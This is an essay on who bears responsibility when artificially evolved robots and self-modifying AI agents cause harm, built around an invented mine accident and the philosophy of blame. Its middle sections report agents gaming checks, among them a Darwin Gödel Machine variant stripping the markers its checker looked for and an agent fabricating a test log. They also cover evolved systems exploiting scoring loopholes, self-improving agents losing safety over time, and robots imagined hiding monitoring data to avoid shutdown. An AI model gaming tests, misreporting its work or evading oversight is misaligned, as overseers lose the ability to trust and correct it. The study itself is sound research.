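# Who is responsible for what an evolving system does?

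## What do people still decide when a system evolves?

Artificial evolution produces machines and programs without anyone designing each one directly. Engineers test a population of candidate designs, let the better ones reproduce with small changes, and repeat this for many generations. Computer scientists borrowed the idea from biology towards the end of the twentieth century. For most of the time since, the evolving things have been programs or simulated robots. Companies can now rent such a process as a cloud service, and a few research groups are trying to move it into physical robots.

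If an evolved machine injures someone, it is not obvious who is responsible, because no engineer designed the part that did the damage. But someone built the process that produced the part, someone kept that process running, and someone put the machine to work. One can argue for blaming any of these people, for holding the machine itself responsible, or for accepting that the injury was nobody's fault. Choosing between these positions requires knowing fairly exactly what people decide in such a process and what they leave to it.

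### Variation, inheritance and selection

A population evolves only when its members differ, offspring inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more offspring than others. Engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves, but Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Evolution* that those machines did not evolve, because every copy was identical to the original and there was nothing to select. Picking the best robot out of a batch isn't evolution either if the next batch is built from the original designs.

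A robot's offspring inherit a specification sheet, the genotype, which describes a body and its control software. The phenotype is the physical robot that printers and assembly arms make from the sheet. To produce a new robot, the system writes a new genotype, either by randomly changing one parent's sheet (mutation) or by randomly mixing the sheets of two parents (recombination), and then builds the robot. Robots that perform well are more likely to become parents, but this isn't guaranteed, so luck has some influence on which designs survive.

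Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, describe how robots could evolve in an unattended factory in a remote place. Each robot goes out to work, and the factory scores it in proportion to its performance. The factory then takes the whole generation apart and builds the next one by recombining the designs and reusing the components of the fittest. In another of their schemes, newborn robots spend an infancy learning basic skills, and those that fail to learn never reproduce. A robot's behaviour can therefore come from its genotype or from what it learned after assembly, and an accident investigator would want to know which.

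Programs can evolve in much the same way. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs that all attempt the same problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a large language model generates new variants, and ordinary code called the evaluator runs each one and returns a number. The evaluator is the fitness function, the rule or measure that determines which variants reproduce. One run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*), so nobody is going to read them all.

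### What people fix and what they leave open

The word "artificial" refers to how much of this people build. *Embodied artificial evolution* applies it to evolving machines partly because humans engineer the reproduction and selection operators and the way they fit together. Most of the human decisions come before the first generation exists:

- The encoding, which settles what a genotype can describe. In the robot system that Eiben and colleagues outline, a genotype lists the shapes and sizes of printable parts, the number and position of ready-made components such as batteries, sensors and motors, and the control software. Leaving a cutting tool out of the parts store rules out that tool. It does not rule out a printed part that happens to have a sharp edge.
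- The mutation and recombination operators, including how often they act and how large the changes are. These are usually simple, and complexity comes from their interaction, as Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) observed in *Evolution of Things*. They add that an experimenter can easily swap one mutation operator for another in a robot population, while a comparable change inside a living cell may be close to impossible.
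- The fitness function. This is where people's priorities enter most directly. When the retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts, its data scientists combined accuracy over 7 days with accuracy over 28 and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand. Someone there had decided that running out of stock was worse than having too much of it.
- The environment in which candidates prove themselves, whether a simulation, a test hall or the real site. Robots that do well in simulation often behave very differently outside it.
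- The rate of reproduction. In a computer this is one line of code. With physical robots that reproduce on their own, keeping the population from dying out or exploding could be a hard problem, and people may end up not fixing the rate at all.

Nobody decides in advance which designs will emerge or how they will arise. Large evolutionary changes often occur when existing features combine to serve a new function, and both the direction and the size of such a change are hard to predict. Nobody decides how a candidate will earn its score either. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its own evaluator, yet Bäuerle and colleagues report candidates that got high scores by returning a type of data the scoring code was not written to handle. In such cases, a person unknowingly wrote the loophole, and the evolutionary process produced the program that exploited it.

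In the same study, eleven mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They typically started with a clear objective but had not worked out the constraints, and they kept revising the problem statement and the scoring as results came in. Earlier internal tests had shown that first specifications were not always right. So people working with an evolving system often get many chances to change their minds after the start, and each run they let continue is another decision. This affects how much they can later excuse by saying what they didn't know at the beginning.

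Some systems contain an evolutionary loop that nobody set out to build. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a check for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An assessor would ask whether the agents can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or tools persist from one instance to the next, and whether anything alters them along the way. The assessor would also ask what selects among them and what the agents can reach in the outside world. Selection might come from benchmark results, user engagement or sales, even if nobody wrote a fitness function.

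*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, names the two ends of this range. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no one controls. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers disagree with the philosopher Maarten Boudry about how close present AI has come to the ecosystem scenario.

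### Designing the process instead of the product

*Robot Evolution* brought the question of responsibility to this field. Its four authors, Ágoston Eiben, Jacintha Ellers, Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm, work in computer science, ecology, philosophy and law. They distinguish first-order design, in which an engineer builds a robot for a task, from second-order design, in which an engineer builds an evolutionary system that then builds the robot. The second-order designer has less influence on the end product because the process is complex and partly random. Eiben and colleagues conclude that ethical and safety concerns have to become design principles for the people who set up the process, since these people never work on the finished robot.

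The line between the two is less sharp than the names suggest. A firm that trains a neural network does not write the network's internal settings by hand, and a dog breeder does not specify each of the dog's features. Evolution adds descent, so a choice someone made in the first generation passes through dozens of later ones, each with its own random changes, and it may be hard to say how much of the result goes back to that choice. The four authors say that people write the robots' genetic code and the operators that mutate and recombine it, but that it is "not clear to what extent" these people can answer for effects several generations later. They also note that robots, unlike animals, are easy to observe. An engineer can log the whole family tree and inspect a new genotype before anything is built from it.

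Their central claim is that a process without a "steering wheel" still needs people with assigned responsibilities. They argue that someone should be there to answer for it if things go wrong. Even before then, they say, people have to take charge of particular parts of the process, because otherwise no one can control it effectively.

The second reason is less familiar. Philosophers normally say that a person must have some control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Eiben and colleagues accept this but also claim the reverse, that control depends on responsibility. This isn't circular if the responsibility is assigned before the control is needed. Blaming someone for an accident in March requires that she had some control in March. Giving her the job in January of watching the population, with the authority to stop it, helps create that control. The argument still needs evidence that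 people given such a job on paper will do it, which Eiben and colleagues assert but don't test. Their control measures, such as building all offspring in one central place, also depend on people doing this job, since somebody has to look at the monitors and be willing to shut the place down.

They also adopt the idea of a responsibility gap, which they say opens when there are serious risks for which someone should take responsibility and there is no obvious candidate. In the case of an accident, there is a gap if someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions for answering for it. Whether evolving systems produce such gaps depends on who the candidates are and what the conditions are.

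### Designer, operator, user

The designer builds the encoding, sources of variation and fitness function that make up the evolutionary process. The operator runs the process and can monitor, limit or stop it. The user puts the evolved products to work and may help select them by keeping some and discarding others.

One organisation can fill all of these roles. Google built AlphaEvolve, ran it, and used the results in its own chip designs, database and compilers. On 9 July 2026 it opened the system to all its cloud customers, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. A customer supplies a baseline algorithm, defines how to score the candidates, runs them in its own test environment and puts the winner into production, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*.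 The customer is therefore a user, and also a designer because it wrote the fitness function. It shares the operator's role with Google, because the search runs on Google's platform. JetBrains, a software company and early customer, said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

Roles also overlap when people evolve robots. Nitschke and Eiben use the term "robot breeding" for a set-up in which the user drives evolution and stops when a robot is good enough. In their scheme, either an algorithm or a human breeder can pick the parents. A person who picks parents by eye does the job of the fitness function, whatever her title in the contract. We should therefore ask which of the decisions listed above each party made.

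### What it means to be responsible

The word "responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible for an outcome in one sense but not another. She is causally responsible if something she did helped bring the outcome about, but this settles very little about whether she deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame for it. A small child can also cause harm without deserving any blame.

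A person has backward-looking responsibility when others may rightly blame her for something that has happened, or make her explain or repair it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It often follows fault, but strict liability does not require fault, so a company can owe money for an accident in which it did nothing wrong. Forward-looking responsibility is the task of seeing that things go well from now on. A night guard has this responsibility even on nights when nothing happens.

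Philosophers also use the term "forward-looking" for some accounts of blame, which differ from assigning someone a task in advance. On these accounts, associated with Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, the point of blaming people is to improve what they and others do later. Critics reply that this could justify blaming someone known to be innocent whenever it would have good effects. The objection counts against anyone who would pick a culprit after a robot accident simply to keep the industry careful. It does not apply to assigning a task in advance, because that does not involve blaming anyone.

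Philosophers usually require two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person had enough control over what she did. The knowledge condition concerns what she was aware of, or should have been. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second with an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign above the button that explained what it did. Most philosophers hold that ignorance is at most a partial excuse when it is the person's own fault.

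Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be responsible, and the answer matters a lot for evolving systems. Some say he must have believed that this kind of event, a broken arm, could happen. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Many require only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, whether or not he did. On the strict view, people who set up an evolutionary process will nearly always have an excuse, because the particular thing that goes wrong tends to be something nobody imagined. On the looser view they rarely will, because anyone who reads the literature on artificial evolution knows that it produces surprises, and can easily see that a surprise in a heavy machine could injure people.

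### An accident in a mine

An invented case makes these distinctions easier to apply, since deployed robots do not yet evolve their own bodies. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that evolving bodies together with control software has worked in simulation, but this does not show that robots in use can redesign their hardware. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists hardware evolution as a longer-term target. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade. The possible uses they envisioned included work in ultra-deep mines.

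A laboratory designs a process that evolves inspection robots for mines. It writes the encoding, the mutation and recombination operators and the scoring rule. A robot earns points for every metre of tunnel it inspects and every fault it finds, and a few more for scrap metal it brings back, because the underground building station can turn scrap into new parts. A mining company runs the process and can monitor the scores, limit the number of robots and stop the station at any time. The station builds twenty robots a day, and each week's 140 robots make up one generation. At the end of the week, the site crews choose which high scorers to keep, and only those become parents. The crews like robots that bring back metal because it keeps the station from running short of parts.

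In week 40, a robot cuts a cable to get the metal inside, and the accident injures a worker. By the end of that week, the station has built 5,600 robots.

The laboratory is the designer, the company is the operator, and the crews are users who also select. None of them told a robot to cut anything, and the scoring rule doesn't mention cables. The accident is an example of what Eiben and colleagues call maladaptation risk, in which evolution for a task produces behaviour that serves the task but harms people. Their examples are robots that take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. It is not known whether anyone in the mine asked where all the metal was coming from.

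A calculation shows how the robots could have got to this point. Suppose that in week 1 a mutation gives one robot a gripper with an edge sharp enough to shear off stuck scrap, and that robots with this edge leave on average 20 percent more offspring than the others, because they score slightly higher and the crews keep them slightly more often. The ratio of robots with the edge to robots without it starts at 1 to 139 and grows by a factor of 1.2 every week. That gives about 6 robots with the edge in week 11, 30 in week 21 and 126 out of 140 in week 40. These numbers hold only if offspring always inherit the edge and it survives the first weeks, when bad luck could easily have removed the only robot that had it. Nobody decided to breed robots that cut at any point in those 40 weeks, and a crew member who compared one week's robots with the previous week's would have found them almost the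 same.

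## How much of the outcome can anyone foresee or control?

Nobody at the mine could have predicted in week 1 that a robot would cut that cable in week 40. But someone could have predicted the general kind of harm, which was that robots earning points for metal would eventually take metal that was still in use.

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. "Something will go wrong" is a safe prediction about most machines, but nobody can act on it. A useful prediction is narrow enough to suggest a precaution, such as no longer giving points for metal, and broad enough that someone could make it before the accident. How often people can make such predictions about an evolving system is partly an empirical question, and decades of experiments bear on it.

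### One robot in a thousand

The mine's station builds 20 robots a day, or 7,300 a year. Suppose each new robot has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous trait. The probability of a year without a dangerous robot is then 0.999^7,300, or about 0.07 percent. The company therefore has a 99.9 percent chance of building at least one, and should expect about seven. But any given robot is very likely to be harmless, and no one can say in advance which ones will be dangerous.

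Suppose the company tests every new robot before release, and the test catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones. On average, 1 robot in 100,000 is then both dangerous and released. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.99999^7,300, or about 7 percent. Over ten years it is about 52 percent. The company still can't predict which robot will get through, but it has greatly reduced the risk.

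This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the robots as independent, although they are related. If the test misses 1 dangerous robot in 100 by chance, as with a sensor that sometimes fails, then the offspring of a robot that got through each face the same 99 percent chance of being caught, and the trait soon disappears. But if the test misses a robot because of something heritable, such as a blade that stays folded unless there is metal nearby, its offspring will pass as well.

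Suppose such a robot gets through in the first week of the year, and its trait brings the same 20 percent advantage in offspring as the sharp edge in the earlier calculation. If the line grows steadily, about 3,400 of that year's robots, nearly half, will have the trait. But most lines that begin with a single robot die out early, even with an advantage. If the number of offspring varies randomly around its average (a Poisson distribution), this line has about a 31 percent chance of lasting. So if all the misses are of the heritable kind, the chance that such a line gets started in a given year is roughly 2 percent. The simple calculation leaves out this possibility.

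The test removes the dangerous robots it can detect, so any left to breed are ones it can't detect. The test doesn't by itself make dangerous robots more common, but the undetected ones spread if the dangerous trait also earns points or pleases the crews.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also uncertain. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful robots is below about 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 harmless robots in a row. The station needs 150 days to build that many, and by then the early ones are a poor guide to what it is building.

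### Passing the test without doing the task

Something similar to the folded blade happened to Charles Ofria while he was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with high mutation rates. His case is one of 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Ofria wanted to block any mutation that made an organism copy itself faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

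Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, which helped but did not stop the rise. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting past the test. Ofria finally tracked copying speed along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

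None of these organisms had any intention to deceive. The test removed fast organisms that showed their speed and spared fast ones that didn't.

Other cases in the collection involved a score but no screening test. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, rewarded candidates for matching correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and other candidates perfect scores. In another project, Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump by scoring the height of their centre of gravity. This sometimes produced tall towers that did not move. When he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, he got creatures on long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

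We can't infer from these stories how often such things happen, since the organisers chose the best of 90 submissions. But Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. An experienced practitioner should therefore expect some loophole without knowing which. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. Anyone who investigates the mine should worry about this bias, because the connection between points for scrap and a cut cable looks obvious after the accident, but in week 1 it would have been one of many things that might have gone wrong.

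### A circuit its maker could not fully explain

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip. His paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using at most 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. He ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit needed only 32 cells. A few of these had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. Thompson suggested they might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

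Thompson had a much better idea of when the circuit would fail. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range that the population had been exposed to during evolution, but imperfectly outside that range. When he moved the best circuit to a different part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 percent, and another 100 generations there restored perfect performance. Thompson recognised that evolved circuits can become too closely fitted to the conditions in which they evolved. He planned to counter this by using about ten chips at different temperatures, which did not require knowing what the unconnected cells were doing.

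The chip also had one-way internal connections, so no configuration could damage it, and Thompson could let the process try any of them. The chip's designers had ruled out this kind of harm without predicting which circuits the process would produce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are unattainable in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests and an evolving population.

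The experiment began with one coding agent, a program that used an existing language model to write software and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It was more likely to choose agents with high scores and few children. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The system then tested this child on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked and could still edit code. The language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same throughout.

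The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two simpler versions did worse, one in which the original agent wrote all the modifications and one that kept no archive and always built on its latest working agent. The improvements were sensible ones, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. So the people who set up the process had considerable control over its general direction, though they chose none of these improvements.

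The scores need careful interpretation because choosing the best of many candidates on a small test selects agents that suit that test or were lucky on it, as well as good agents. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7 percent on the full set. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both.

The agents also sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that made up a log of successful software tests, which it later took as evidence that its changes worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this behavior through evolution. Their code inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the language model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 and ran 150 rounds.

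Variant 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Variant 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line, but it did so by removing the markers that the checking code looked for, against explicit instructions, and left the problem unsolved. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, and a hurried reviewer might well have approved it.

Zhang and colleagues had foreseen this kind of cheating and hidden the checking code from the agents, because they found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code. The precaution was sensible, but it did not prevent this particular case. Sakana AI credits the record of every change with exposing the trick. If no one had read that record, variant 114's top score would have made it a favoured parent.

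Other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task. A human check between generations would come too late for changes made during a task.

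### Safety that wears off

Variant 114 cheated on what its score was meant to measure, but an agent can also lose a safe habit that nobody was measuring. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" and tested for it in agents that improve themselves by retraining their own language model, storing memories, building tools, or rearranging the steps in which they work. "Evolution" is a loose word for some of this, since a single agent that collects memories has no population or offspring. But the later agent does inherit from the earlier one, and feedback influences what it keeps.

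In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and stored the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate on a set of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. In the workflow experiment, a program searched over 20 rounds for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming tasks, and refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The winning workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which can do more damage when the request is harmful.

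In the tool experiment, agents received two similar tasks in a row, the second of which was security-sensitive. Across eight language models, the agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average.

For anyone monitoring such a system, when its safety declines matters as much as how far. When models retrained themselves on data they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so regular checks would have given some warning. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, safety was stable until the agent granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, so the exact round means little, but it shows that a system can pass every check until it changes.

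Simple precautions helped, though unevenly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original level. When agents encountered outside software with hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7 percent of it. An instruction to check the software for safety before taking it in raised this to 69 percent.

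There is less evidence about physical robots. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in their safeguards. Existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from erasing an ability that safety depends on, and the safeguards mostly don't cover changes to the robot's body. The sharp gripper in the mine would be an example of the second gap.

### What twelve populations had in common

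The evidence so far has mostly been about surprises, which researchers like to report. To learn how predictable evolution is, we need to run the same process several times and compare the results. The biologist Richard Lenski has done this since 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They were nearly identical at the start and live in identical flasks with a little glucose as food. Every day, researchers transfer 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back over six or seven generations.

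Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) reports that a typical population became about 70 percent fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent. In the populations that kept a normal mutation rate, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in just 2 percent of the genes. But the exact same mutation rarely turned up in two populations. Someone who had watched six of the twelve populations could have predicted roughly how fit the other six would become and which genes were likely to have mutations, but not the specific mutations.

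After about 31,000 generations, one population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally can't do. None of the other populations had done so after 66,000. The change required a rare rearrangement of DNA, which was of little use without other mutations in place. The flasks had contained large amounts of citrate from the start, for reasons unrelated to the experiment. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, the recipe for the growth medium dates from 1950, when citrate made a technique involving penicillin work better, and later laboratories kept the recipe unchanged. A list of everything edible in the flask would have included citrate, just as a list of all the metal in the mine would have included the cables, but nobody could have predicted from either list when, or whether, the material would be used.

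*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many such experiments and finds the same pattern. Results often repeat in broad terms but differ more as biologists describe them in finer detail. Populations also become less predictable as their histories diverge. Those that do equally well where they evolved often differ more in a new environment. Likewise, two robots with the same score in the test hall may not be equally safe in a tunnel.

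An engineer could borrow the method and run twelve simulated mines before building a real one. Anything that appears in nearly all of them should go on the list of hazards. But an outcome that occurs in 1 run out of 12 on average has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of the twelve. Chance probably plays a larger part in the mine than in Lenski's bacteria, because his flasks are about as constant as an environment can be and each population has gone through billions of mutations, while the mine builds 7,300 robots a year.

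### Three kinds of harm to expect

Eiben and colleagues sort the dangers of evolving robots by the part of the evolutionary process that produces them. Reproduction brings multiplication risk, in which the robots become so numerous that they use up space, energy or raw materials, even if no single robot is dangerous. Selection brings maladaptation risk, and the cut cable is an example. Domination risk comes from abilities that emerge without anyone selecting for them directly. Robots that were superior to people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability might end up running human lives, much as a parent decides how far a child may wander.

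Some of these categories are more useful as predictions than others. Anyone can count robots, and as long as they can reproduce only at the station, its limit of 20 a day rules out a population explosion. For maladaptation, an engineer can work out what else would earn points under the scoring rule, then check what is lying around in the tunnels. Predicting domination is, for practical purposes, close to predicting that something will go wrong, because she cannot tell from it what to measure or what would count as an early sign.

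Eiben and colleagues also predict ways robots might evolve to evade human controls. They consider it fairly realistic that robots could stop sharing the data people use to monitor them, a physical version of playing dead. Robots might also acquire big eyes or appealing sounds that make the people in charge fond of them and hesitant to switch them off. They concede that no one can currently model the evolution of real robots in detail, but point out that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right about everything.

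### What people can know, and when

Not knowing which robot would do the damage is a weak excuse. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child even if he didn't know which child might step into the road. On the looser views of what a person must have foreseen, people who evolve heavy machines will usually meet the knowledge condition. On the strict view, a lot depends on how finely one divides the kinds of harm. Since 2021, the published literature has included robots that damage property to get materials, but no one had predicted that a gripper edge would shear a cable.

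The comparison with the driver can mislead, because speeding is wrong even when no one is hurt. A large car manufacturer knows that people will die in its cars this year, but few would blame it for every death. Foreseeing a kind of harm can therefore satisfy the knowledge condition without being enough for blame, which also depends on whether the risk was worth taking and what precautions were available. In the example, an affordable test reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous robot from 99.9 percent to about 7 percent. A company that skipped the test would be much harder to excuse than one that ran it and still released a dangerous robot.

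The control condition is harder to meet. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued against blaming the makers of learning machines on the grounds that they lose control of them. People at the mine control how many robots the station builds, what the robots can reach, what earns points and when to stop, though not which variants appear. Each of these choices changes the probability of an injury, and for most everyday risks that much control is enough for blame. But it can weaken without anyone noticing. Ofria's first test worked only for a while, and a company that installs a test and never revises it may have less and less of the control described in its safety manual.

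Both conditions also look different depending on the week. In week 1, only one of the 140 robots had the sharp edge, and no one had any reason to examine it. By week 30, ten weeks before the accident, about 82 had it. If anyone had kept the records, comparing that week's robots with those from week 1, rather than with the previous week's, would have shown exactly what had spread.

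## Should the designers answer?

Unlike the designer of a collapsed bridge, the designer of an evolutionary process can truthfully say that she never saw the part that failed, because it did not exist until long after she had finished her work. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), built a general argument on excuses of this kind. It covers all machines that learn, including evolved programs, which he lists among the things that their makers no longer control.

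### How the programmer loses control

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manual tells the owner how a device will behave, and this puts the owner in control of it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally has to answer for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer has to answer, because no one expects a candle to do that. In both cases responsibility follows control. For learning machines, the argument then runs as follows:

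1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does there.
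4. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He supports the second premise with a short history of programming. At first, a programmer writes every line of code and can find and fix any error, so she is responsible for the errors. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stored list of facts and rules, she no longer controls the order of the program's steps, but she can still read and correct the list. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers instead of in a list she can read, so she can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network also keeps learning by trial and error while in use, it has to make mistakes to improve, and earlier tests may no longer apply.

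Matthias's next example is a genetic algorithm that evolves a route through a maze, written as a string of lefts and rights. The algorithm finds the route, but the programmer chooses the symbols and knows what each one means. In genetic programming, evolution produces a whole program that solves the problem, and Matthias thinks the programmer loses "even this minimal amount of control". If the result is an agent that works out of her sight, such as a space vehicle, she may not hear about a fault until much later.

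Matthias exaggerates how much control people lose with the step to genetic programming, where they still choose the encoding, the operators and the fitness function. They do lack control over what a particular product will do on a particular occasion, and his argument depends on this being the kind of control that matters.

One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Matthias says the manufacturer is not responsible for "this specific behaviour" because it could not have predicted it. He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. In another footnote, he considers statistical predictions, such as that 97 percent of lifts perform within 1 percent of their optimum. He dismisses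 them because they don't guarantee against errors and so don't help with the question of responsibility.

But for many risky products, including cars, statistics are a large part of the answer. Matthias may be right that no one at the laboratory was responsible for one robot cutting one cable, but the laboratory could still be to blame for exposing miners to robots that earned points for metal.

### What the designers did choose

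Matthias also imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own way of walking. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. He asks why the manufacturer should be responsible. One answer is that, although nobody at the manufacturer chose galloping, somebody there chose the criteria by which the dog optimised its gait and didn't penalise gaits that were dangerous near children.

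An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, generalises this answer. It argues that whatever a system seems to decide reflects objectives, constraints and possible actions that people gave it, so blaming "autonomous behavior" leaves out the people responsible. This is a little too simple for evolution, where designers allow many things they haven't thought of. The laboratory did not decide to allow sharp grippers, but it chose to let the printer make parts of almost any shape and wrote the rule that made a sharp edge useful. Such choices have large effects. When Krcah changed how he scored jumping, he got falling poles instead of towers.

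The laboratory also chose to evolve an inspection robot rather than design one by hand. People use evolution largely because it finds solutions they would not have thought of. Someone who chooses a method for its surprises can't treat a surprise as a complete excuse, particularly if other people bear the risk. The miners did not choose the method and had no say in how much testing was enough.

Choosing an unpredictable method is not always wrong. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) considers a commander who prefers a predictable human procedure to a less proven AI system that would harm fewer civilians. This commander accepts avoidable harm to feel morally safe. Similarly, suppose roof falls in a mine injure four miners a year when hand-designed robots inspect the tunnels. If evolved robots reduced that to two but injured one miner themselves, using them would prevent one injury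 a year overall. But the miner whom the robot injured might never have been under a falling roof, so someone would still owe him a justification.

### Blame that reaches back

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child runs into the road. Hardly anyone accepts this as an excuse, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he was going to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge when the harm happens can still be to blame if the harm goes back to an earlier choice he made with both. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) is sceptical of tracing but explains why it attracts many theorists. They hold that responsibility requires the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and a very drunk driver has lost that capacity.

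The laboratory had time to think when it wrote the scoring rule, and it could have written a different one. If responsibility can be traced back to that choice, the laboratory's lack of control in week 40 is not enough to excuse it.

The knowledge condition is harder to deal with. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases where tracing looks right fail this condition, because the person could not have known where the earlier choice would lead. We then have to give up tracing, rethink the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Evolution looks like an especially bad case for tracing. Everyone knows that drunk drivers cause crashes, but when the laboratory wrote its rule, no one had heard of a gripper that shears cables.

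According to Shabo's *More Trouble with Tracing* (2014), Fischer and Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that we can trace blame back if we describe the later conduct in the right way. In the mine, the right description would be that a robot damaged equipment to get metal. Shabo thinks tracing still has problems, and one clear danger is that we could choose the description after the accident to make almost anything look foreseeable. But the laboratory could have used this description beforehand to find a precaution, such as giving points only for metal from marked scrap heaps.

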